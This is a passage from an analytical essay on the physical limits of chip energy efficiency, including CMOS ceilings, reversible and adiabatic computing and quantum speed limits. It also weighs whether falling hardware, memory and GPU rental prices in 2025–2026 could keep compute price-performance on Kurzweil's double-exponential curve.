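Ho and colleagues estimated how efficient CMOS chips could become in practice. They considered 4-bit operations, which need the least energy, and added the minimum energy for switching transistors to the minimum for charging wires. They found that leakage would be negligible as long as the voltage was not too low.

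| Quantity | Current chips | Range at the limit |
|---|---|---|
| Energy per switch, without wires | 10^-16 to 10^-13 J per gate | 3 × 10^-20 to 10^-18 J per transistor |
| Switches per operation | about 15,000 at 16 bits | 30 to 3,000 at 4 bits |
| Wire charged per switch | 240 nm | 12.5 to 190 nm |
| Wire capacitance | 2 pF/cm | 0.2 to 2 pF/cm |
| Voltage | about 0.7 V | 0.1 to 0.6 V |

Ho and colleagues then drew random values from these ranges, spread evenly on a logarithmic scale, and calculated the efficiency for each combination. The central estimate is 4.7 × 10^15 4-bit operations per joule, with a standard deviation of 0.7 orders of magnitude, or a factor of five in either direction. Each doubling of the numbers' length quadruples the parts a simple multiplier needs, so they divide by 16 to get a ceiling of 2.9 × 10^14 16-bit operations per joule, 207 times the efficiency of the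 H100. Within one standard deviation, the remaining improvement is about 40-fold to 1,000-fold.

The central estimate assumes large improvements in wiring. At the middle of each range, the voltage is about 0.25 volts, wires are a fifth of their current length, and capacitance per centimetre is a third of its current value. But capacitance per centimetre has not improved for years. Ho and colleagues cite an argument that chips need at least 0.5 volts in practice. They also cite a roadmap in which the gate pitch, which they use to estimate wire length, shrinks only from 48 to 38 nm by 2037. With 0.5 volts, wires of 190 nm, no change in capacitance per centimetre and 300 switches per operation, the ceiling would be about 3.5 × 10^14 4-bit operations per joule, a thirteenth of the central estimate.

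The model also includes only the short wires inside an arithmetic unit and omits data transfers to and from memory. These choices suit an upper bound, which is what Ho and colleagues set out to estimate, but they mean that a complete processor is unlikely to improve 207-fold. However, the upper bound does not apply to analogue chips, computing inside memory, optical wiring or reversible circuits.

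Frank and Edwards are much more pessimistic about conventional transistors. They estimate that only a 2-fold to 12-fold improvement remains, depending on how far the voltage can fall. Their estimate is lower partly because they count only the energy per switch, whereas Ho and colleagues also allow for fewer switches per operation.

Better designs have contributed a great deal to past efficiency gains. Frank and Edwards compare two supercomputers that each once ranked first in the world, ASCI Red (1997) and Frontier (2022). Frontier performs about 41,600 times as many operations per joule. They attribute a factor of 200 to better transistors and a factor of 208 to better architecture. Even with a 12-fold limit on transistor gains, whole chips could therefore improve by more than that, although designers have already used some of the largest energy savings, such as matrix circuits and short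 number formats.

For low-precision work, hardware has already passed one of the lower estimates of maximum efficiency. *Neuromorphic Computing for Low-Power Artificial Intelligence* (2026) gives a minimum of around 100 femtojoules per operation for CMOS. Nvidia's Rubin (2026) uses between 51 and 66 femtojoules for a 4-bit operation at peak speed.

### Koomey's law and the chips of 2026

The number of computations per joule doubled about every 1.57 years for half a century, a pattern known as Koomey's law. According to Ho and colleagues, the doubling time since 2000 has been about 2.7 years, which reduces the gain per decade from 83-fold to 13-fold. The main reason for the slowdown is the end of Dennard scaling.

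Supercomputer efficiency has improved at a similar pace. *Analysis of the carbon footprint of HPC* (2025) reports that the most efficient system performed 4.5 billion operations per second per watt in late 2013 and 65.4 billion in 2023, which implies a doubling time of about 2.6 years. AI chips have improved somewhat faster. Epoch AI's *Leading ML hardware becomes 40% more energy-efficient each year* (2024) gives a doubling time of two years, and its *AI energy use*, a topic page with entries from 2026, still gives a rate of roughly 40% a year.

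Nvidia's Rubin chip allows a more recent comparison with Ho and colleagues' ceiling. Nvidia lists 50 quadrillion 4-bit operations per second for running AI models and 35 quadrillion for training them. The table uses the lower number because the research firm SemiAnalysis gives it as the speed without skipped operations. The 8-bit and 16-bit speeds are 17.5 and 4 quadrillion, according to a specification table on the technology site Wccftech. *The Cognitive Kardashev Scale* (Sharma, 2026) puts the chip's power at 1.8 to 2.3 kilowatts.

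| Number format | H100, operations per joule | Rubin, operations per joule | CMOS ceiling | Gain left for Rubin |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 16-bit | 1.4 × 10^12 | 1.7 to 2.2 × 10^12 | 2.9 × 10^14 | 130 to 170 times |
| 8-bit | 2.8 × 10^12 | 7.6 to 9.7 × 10^12 | 1.2 × 10^15 | 120 to 150 times |
| 4-bit | not supported | 1.5 to 1.9 × 10^13 | 4.7 × 10^15 | 240 to 310 times |

The central ceiling is still more than 100 times above the newest hardware. At 40% a year, a 200-fold improvement would take about 16 years. Under the less favourable assumptions about wires, Rubin would be only about 20 times below the ceiling at 4 bits.

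Since the H100 came out in 2022, efficiency has risen by about 28% to 36% a year at 8 bits, not far below Epoch AI's long-run rate, but by only 5% to 12% a year at 16 bits. SemiAnalysis reports that Rubin's 16-bit speed is about 1.6 times that of the previous generation, while Sharma's figures show that power per chip has roughly doubled. By these figures, a 16-bit operation takes at least as much energy on Rubin as on its predecessor. Peak figures may understate Rubin's progress because, as Sharma notes, its faster memory and links reduce the energy complete systems use to move data.

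Transistors are improving more slowly than AI chips. In June 2026, IBM announced a manufacturing process with stacked transistors. *We Thought Computer Chips Were Running Out of Room* (Lee, 2026) reports that the process is up to 70% more energy-efficient than the 2 nm process IBM announced in 2021, and could reach the market within about five years. A 70% gain over the five years between the two announcements corresponds to a doubling time of six and a half years.

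### How reversible computing avoids the limit

Landauer considered escaping the limit with a machine that never deleted anything, but its records would quickly have filled its memory. In 1973 Charles Bennett, a colleague at IBM, showed how a computer could avoid this problem. It runs a calculation forward, copies the answer, and then runs the calculation backward, which returns its working memory to the starting state without erasing it. According to Quanta Magazine, this takes twice as long as an ordinary calculation. In 1989 Bennett showed that slightly more memory can greatly reduce the extra time.

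Running a program this way on an ordinary chip would save nothing, because the transistors would still waste the energy used to charge the wires. A conventional circuit connects a wire abruptly to the power supply and loses ½CV² as heat, however low the wire's resistance. An adiabatic circuit raises the voltage gradually instead. If charge CV flows through a resistance R at a steady rate over a time t, the current is CV/t and the heat is

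(CV/t)² × R × t = (RC/t) × CV²

If t is 20 times RC, the circuit loses a tenth as much energy as heat as a conventional one does. Doubling t halves this loss. The power supply recovers the rest of the energy when the voltage falls and reuses it in the next cycle.

Such a circuit still needs reversible logic. *RENESIS* (2026), which presents a tool for designing these circuits, explains that a circuit can return charge to the supply only by undoing the computation that put it there. If the circuit erases the bit instead, it loses the full switching energy, which is thousands of times Landauer's limit. Reversible logic therefore saves far more energy in practice than the limit alone suggests.

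### What reversible chips cost

The main drawback is lower speed. Halving a chip's speed halves the energy per operation, so the chip draws a quarter of the power. Two such chips do the same work as one at full speed, on half the power. A hundredfold saving would need about a hundred times as many chips, each running at 1% of full speed. This estimate ignores leakage, which wastes energy for as long as an operation lasts. Frank and Edwards calculate that efficiency is highest when leakage accounts for half the power, and that slowing the chip further reduces it.

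Reversible circuits also need extra wires and storage for intermediate results, and extra operations to undo them. The slowness matters less for AI than for most work because AI runs many calculations in parallel. Whether a buyer would accept so many more chips depends mainly on the price of chips relative to electricity.

In Frank and Edwards's model, adiabatic circuits did up to about 100 times as much work as the best conventional ones for the same area and power, or about 400 times as much at the same voltage. These figures exclude the overheads of reversible logic and apply only to chips that run very cool. In one comparison at standard voltages, the advantage was 21-fold at 0.18 watts per square centimetre. The advantage shrinks as power rises, because the work done by adiabatic circuits grows only with the square root of power, while that done by conventional circuits grows in proportion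 to it. By that scaling, it would vanish at the H100's 86 watts per square centimetre. Adiabatic circuits are therefore better suited to stacks of many layers, where each layer has to run cool.

### Test chips

DeBenedictis counts about a dozen research programmes that have built adiabatic CMOS test chips. Many worked as expected, but none led to a chip complex enough to sell. DeBenedictis attributes this mainly to the power supply, which has to store and return the chip's energy on every cycle. The supply uses inductors to do this, and ordinary inductors waste too much of the energy.

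Superconducting inductors could solve the problem for small chips that already run cold, such as controllers for quantum computers. DeBenedictis calculates that one layer of superconducting material is enough for such a controller. Converting an AI chip like Nvidia's B200 would take hundreds of layers.

In August 2025, the London company Vaire Computing tested Ice River, a chip that combines reversible logic with an on-chip power supply that recycles energy. Science News' *This experimental computer chip reuses energy* reports that it used about 30% less energy than a regular chip doing the same computation. According to Quantum Zeitgeist's *Vaire A British Startup Validates Reversible Computing*, a conventional driver would have used 1.41 times as much energy for an adder circuit and 1.77 times as much for a simple array of capacitors. Vaire made the chip on a 22 nm process and ran it at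 500 MHz, about a quarter of the H100's clock speed.

The adder's saving is real but equals only about one year of progress at the rate Epoch AI measures for AI chips. It is also below the 50% that simulations had predicted for the power supply, according to eeNews Europe. Vaire put most of its effort into that supply and kept the logic simple. It intends its second chip to be competitive in power, performance and area.

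The website FirstPrinciples cites theoretical estimates that reversible chips could be up to 4,000 times as efficient as conventional ones. It also reports that Vaire hopes to have a commercially competitive chip by 2027 or 2028. DeBenedictis told Science News that Vaire was much closer to a useful reversible chip than anyone before it, but still had "a challenge ahead".

### The quantum limit on speed

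The commenter on moridinamael's post also mentioned the Margolus–Levitin theorem, which limits the speed of computing and applies to reversible machines too. To change a bit, a system must move to a state perfectly distinguishable from its old one. Under quantum mechanics, this takes at least h/(4E), where h is Planck's constant and E is the system's average energy above its lowest possible level. A system with one joule of energy can therefore make at most 4/h, or about 6 × 10^33, such changes per second.

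The theorem concerns the energy a system contains, which it can keep and reuse, not the energy it turns into heat. Even a bit with 2.87 × 10^-21 joules, Landauer's limit at room temperature, could change 1.7 × 10^13 times per second, about 9,500 times the H100's clock rate. With the 2 × 10^-16 joules that Frank and Edwards expect in a logic signal around 2030, the maximum would be more than 600 million times that clock rate. Heat and the delay in charging wires limit chips to much lower speeds than this theorem does.

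## Whether falling prices can outrun the physical limits

Physical limits restrict a chip's performance, but price-performance also depends on its price. In the comments on *Super-Exponential versus Exponential Growth in Compute Price-Performance*, Moridinamael suggested that as demand for AI grows, chip prices might fall fast enough to keep price-performance on the fitted curve even if chip speed grows much more slowly. Large AI models run on many chips at once, so halving the price of a chip helps a buyer about as much as doubling its speed.

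The argument is sound as far as hardware prices go. An H100 sold for about $30,000 in 2023. If manufacturers learned to make the same chip for $30, its price-performance would rise a thousandfold with no change in its transistors. Landauer's limit doesn't rule this out, because it concerns heat and sets no minimum price for a machine. But the owner of a $30 chip would still have to pay for the electricity it uses.

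### The cost of an operation

Ignoring buildings, cooling and staff, the cost of one operation is

c = P/(vL) + Er

P is the price of the machine, v is its speed in operations per second, and L is its working life in seconds, so it performs vL operations in total. E is the energy per operation in joules, and r is the price of a joule of electricity. The first term, P/(vL), can fall towards zero as hardware gets cheaper. The second term, rE, cannot fall below r times the minimum energy per operation.

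An H100 costs $30,000, and running it at full speed for four years takes about $1,700 of electricity at $0.07 per kilowatt-hour. Ho and colleagues assume five years at $0.10 per kilowatt-hour and get about $3,000. Hardware is therefore most of the cost today. But even if the H100 were free, the cost of an operation would fall only about 18-fold, and Kurzweil's curve rises by that much in less than four years.

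If a chip were free and reached the highest efficiency that Ho and colleagues expect from conventional technology, a dollar would buy about 3,700 times as many 16-bit operations as it does on the H100. The double-exponential curve rises by the same factor between 2023 and 2033. Ho and colleagues likewise conclude that, as long as electricity stays expensive, the limit on energy efficiency caps how many operations a fixed budget can buy, however cheap the hardware becomes.

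### When electricity would cost more than the machine

At $0.07 per kilowatt-hour, $1,000 buys about 14,300 kilowatt-hours, enough to run a 400-watt machine for four years. A $1,000 machine that draws more than 400 watts costs more to run over that time than to buy. The table shows when a machine on Kurzweil's curve, as given in *The Law of Accelerating Returns Revisited*, would reach that point under four assumptions about efficiency. The last two columns replace the curve with constant growth rates, starting from the RX 7600's price-performance in 2023.

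| Energy per operation | Speed at 400 watts, operations per second | Kurzweil's equation | Doubling every 2.5 years | Growth of 49% a year |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Conventional (CMOS) ceiling, 16-bit | 1.2 × 10^17 | 2026 | 2049 | 2041 |
| Conventional (CMOS) ceiling, 4-bit | 1.9 × 10^18 | 2029–30 | 2059 | 2048 |
| 100 kT | 9.8 × 10^20 | 2037 | 2082 | 2064 |
| One erased bit (kT ln 2) | 1.4 × 10^23 | 2042 | 2100 | 2076 |

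The last two rows assume greater efficiency than any conventional circuit could reach, since even the most efficient 4-bit multiplier switches about 30 transistors per operation. The whole table also assumes that machines reach their maximum efficiency in time, but actual chips are far below it. At the 4-bit efficiency of Nvidia's Rubin, a $1,000 machine on the curve in 2026 would draw 6 to 7 kilowatts and use $14,000 to $18,000 of electricity in four years.

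Kurzweil's measure counts only the price of hardware, so crossing the 400-watt line would not break his curve, but it would make the measure much less useful. In 2035, a $1,000 machine on the curve would use about $106,000 of electricity over four years, even at the 4-bit ceiling. Halving the machine's price would save its owner less than half a percent of the combined cost of hardware and electricity.

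A looser physical limit would delay the crossing only briefly on a double exponential. Going from the 4-bit ceiling to one erased bit per operation allows 74,000 times the efficiency. Kurzweil's curve covers that gain in less than 13 years, while an exponential that doubles every 2.5 years takes 40. A tenfold cut in the price of electricity would also have little effect, delaying the crossing at the 4-bit ceiling by less than three years on Kurzweil's curve and about eight on the slower exponential.

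Reversible computing would remove the fixed minimum. Hanson (2013), in *A Future Of Pipes*, shows how cheaper hardware would then affect the cost of computing. A reversible processor uses less energy per operation when it runs more slowly, so an operation costs p/s + qs, where s is the speed, p is the hardware cost per unit of time, and q reflects the price of energy. This cost is lowest, at 2√(pq), when the two terms are equal. If hardware became 100 times cheaper, computation would become only 10 times cheaper, because the owner would buy more processors and run each one more slowly.

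Applying the square root to Kurzweil's equation halves the growth rate on a logarithmic scale. The curve would still be a double exponential, but each doubling would take twice as long. This assumes that the price of reversible hardware follows the curve, and it ignores leakage.

### Why two exponentials do not make a superexponential

Moridinamael also suggested that a superexponential arises easily from an economic exponential "inside" a technological one. If chip speed grows as e^(at) and price falls as e^(−bt), price-performance is speed divided by price, or e^((a+b)t), which is still an exponential with a higher but constant growth rate. For example, if speed doubled every 2.7 years and price halved every five, price-performance would double every 1.75 years indefinitely.

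The word "inside" might instead mean that growing spending raises the rate of technical progress. That can produce a double exponential only under the conditions of Kurzweil's first derivation, and the evidence on chip research contradicts those conditions. Moridinamael thought the economic trend was probably superexponential by itself. That would be enough mathematically, but prices would then have to fall by a larger percentage each year than the year before.

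Progress slows because the cost formula adds the hardware and electricity terms instead of multiplying them. If both terms fall exponentially at different rates, the slower one makes up a growing share of the total and eventually determines how fast the total falls. Suppose the hardware cost of an operation fell 2.2-fold a year, roughly the curve's current pace, while energy efficiency improved by 40% a year. Starting from the H100's costs, electricity would account for more than half the total after about six years. The total would fall about 1.7-fold in the following year, then gradually slow towards 1.4-fold a year.

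### Where price cuts could come from

Profit margins leave some room for prices to fall. Nvidia's gross margin, the share of revenue left after production costs, was 74.8% in the quarter to October 2026, according to Tom's Hardware's *Nvidia's revenue hits $115.8 billion as Vera Rubin generates $20 billion* (2026). Selling everything at production cost would cut prices about fourfold.

That would leave no money for research. A year earlier, NVIDIA (2025) reported quarterly revenue of $57.0 billion and operating income of $36.0 billion. After a 2.7-fold price cut, revenue would still have covered research and other running costs, but operating income would have been zero.

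The margin on a single chip may be higher. Epoch AI's *NVIDIA’s B200 costs around $6,400 to produce, with memory accounting for half* compares the production cost with reported selling prices of $30,000 to $40,000, which implies that Nvidia could cut the price by a factor of about five or six before reaching the production cost. The estimate leaves out research and development, and Epoch AI notes that Nvidia probably earns a lower margin on the complete systems that bring in most of its revenue.

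A fourfold price cut would equal less than two years of growth on Kurzweil's curve, and a sixfold cut would equal a little over two years. Nvidia could make such a cut only once. The average AI chip in 2026 is about 420 times below the curve, so a fourfold cut would leave it about 100 times below.

A commenter on moridinamael's post put Nvidia's margins at 80% to 90% and argued that ordinary competition could raise price-performance about tenfold, to more than 10^15 operations per second per $1,000. Another commenter replied that the card in the post, the RX 7600, came from AMD, which made $0.4 billion of operating income on $23 billion of revenue in 2023. A 2% price cut across its whole business would have left AMD with an operating loss.

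Larger volumes also reduce costs, as Wright's law describes. According to Epoch AI, the computing power of the AI chips sold each quarter grows 2.5-fold a year. Performance per dollar has grown 1.49-fold a year. If rising output caused all of that improvement, each doubling cut the cost of computing power by about 26%. For performance per dollar to grow 2.2-fold a year, the curve's current pace, output would then have to grow about sixfold a year and spending on chips 2.8-fold.

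Buyers could not increase their spending 2.8-fold a year for long. In its *Q2 2027 Earnings Call* (2026), NVIDIA expected the five largest cloud companies to invest nearly $800 billion in 2026 and $1.3 trillion in 2027. If their investment instead grew 2.8-fold a year from 2026, it would reach almost $50 trillion in 2030, more than the annual output of the United States. This calculation probably understates the difficulty, because better designs and shorter number formats account for some of the recent improvement.

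Manufacturers could also save money by making one mature design for many years. They would pay off their factories, reduce defects and spend less on new designs. Epoch AI's breakdown of the B200 suggests how much this might save:

| Part of the cost | Estimate |
|---|---|
| High-bandwidth memory | $2,900 |
| Advanced packaging | $1,100 |
| Chips and memory lost when packaging fails | about $1,000 |
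| Logic dies | $900 |
| Everything else | about $500 |

Perfect packaging would save about $1,000 per chip. Factory costs make up nearly a third of the reported price of a 2 nm wafer. If the share is similar for the B200's older process, using factories that had already paid for themselves would cut the cost of the logic dies by about $300. With both savings and no profit margin, a B200 would sell for about $5,100, between an eighth and a sixth of its current price. That reduction equals two to three years of growth on Kurzweil's curve. Savings on memory and packaging could lower the price further, but the energy per operation would stay the same unless the design changed.

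In the breakdown, logic dies account for less than 15% of the B200's production cost, so a rise in transistor cost has only a small direct effect on the price of such a chip. The price of memory has about three times as much effect.

### Chip, memory and rental prices in 2025 and 2026

Demand for AI has grown enormously since moridinamael's post, but most of the improvement in price-performance has come from faster chips, not cheaper ones. By Epoch AI's calculations, the H100's price fell by about a fifth, after inflation, between early 2023 and 2025. The average dollar bought 49% more performance each year because buyers moved to newer chips.

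Nvidia's customers now also pay more for each watt of hardware. The company says it can earn about $18 per watt of data-centre capacity with the generation that includes the H100, $25 with Blackwell and $40 with Rubin. Four years of electricity for one watt costs about $2.45 at $0.07 per kilowatt-hour. On Kurzweil's curve, hardware at the 4-bit ceiling would have to cost less than $2 per watt in 2030.

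Part of the increase comes from Nvidia selling more of the equipment in a data centre, including processors and networking. Nvidia says that Rubin systems produce tokens at a thirty-fifth of the cost of the previous generation. That saving would come from higher performance, because the price per watt has risen.

Memory has become much more expensive. Contract prices for conventional DRAM rose by 45% to 50% in the last quarter of 2025, according to figures from the research firm TrendForce in Evertiq's *Price rally lifts 4Q25 DRAM revenue 29.4% QoQ* (2026). TrendForce forecast a further rise of 90% to 95% in the first quarter of 2026. A Chinese report, IT之家's *AI 需求旺盛致内存供应紧张，集邦咨询预估 2026Q4 DRAM 合约价环比涨 20%* (2026), gives increases of about 80% and 40% for the next two quarters.

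If the forecast was right, these increases amount to about a sevenfold rise in prices in a year. The average price buyers paid probably rose less. Industry revenue grew from $41.4 billion in the third quarter of 2025 to $192.6 billion a year later, according to 聯合新聞網's *TrendForce：北美CSP追加訂單驅動 第3季DRAM產業營收季增24.5%* (2026). Unless shipments fell, the average price therefore rose at most 4.7-fold.

High-bandwidth memory, the kind in AI chips, has more stable contract prices than conventional DRAM. But if its price doubled, a B200 would cost at least 45% more to make. IT之家 says Nvidia is reportedly considering stacks of eight memory layers instead of 12 for its Rubin Ultra chip. The same supply of memory would then be enough for 50% more chips, each with a third less memory. Such a chip could have better price-performance when measured by peak speed, which doesn't account for memory, but be less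 useful for large models.

Rental prices have risen too. The venture capital firm Andreessen Horowitz found that between January and October 2026, rents rose by 160% for the H200 (an H100 with more memory), 120% for the B200 and 35% for the H100, according to Asianet Newsable's *NVDA Stock Ticks Higher Overnight*. An H100 renter therefore got about 26% less computation per dollar in October than in January. Rents also rose for the A100, which is six years old.

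Price levels and percentage changes vary between sources. *Какая амортизация GPU?* (2026), a Russian report based on a different price index, says that the hourly price of an H100 rose from just under $2 in January to nearly $3 by August, and that of a B200 from just under $5 to between $5.50 and $5.80. In mid-October, EconoTimes' *H100 Rental Measures Diverge, With Transactions at $2.74 an Hour* (2026) put the median advertised rate for an H100 at $3.53. The cloud company Nebius also raised its hourly list prices on 1 October, from $3.85 to $4.50 for an H100 and from $7.15 to $8.50 for a B200, according to Asianet Newsable's *NBIS Stock Rallies As Neocloud Operator Hikes Prices* (2026).

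These rents are far above the cost of energy. At $0.07 per kilowatt-hour, an H100 uses about five cents of electricity an hour, less than 2% of the $2.74 that customers were paying. Computing is therefore expensive in 2026 because of scarcity rather than Landauer's limit, and a shortage can end much sooner than a physical limit can change.

Prices could fall quickly if supply caught up. Early in 2026, rents for the H100 and B200 dropped to about 23% below their January level before recovering, according to *ИИ возвращает в строй старые видеокарты Nvidia* (2026). Memory prices are also rising more slowly, partly because many contracts now have price caps. TrendForce expects conventional DRAM prices to rise by 10% to 15% in the last quarter of 2026. But the end of a shortage mostly reverses earlier price increases, so it would not produce the lasting, accelerating fall in prices that moridinamael's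 argument needs.

Nvidia told investors in August that memory prices were "headed even higher into next year" and that its own price increases would take effect early in 2027. It expects supply to remain a bottleneck until at least January 2028, which would leave two years for price cuts to produce the gains that moridinamael forecast for 2030.
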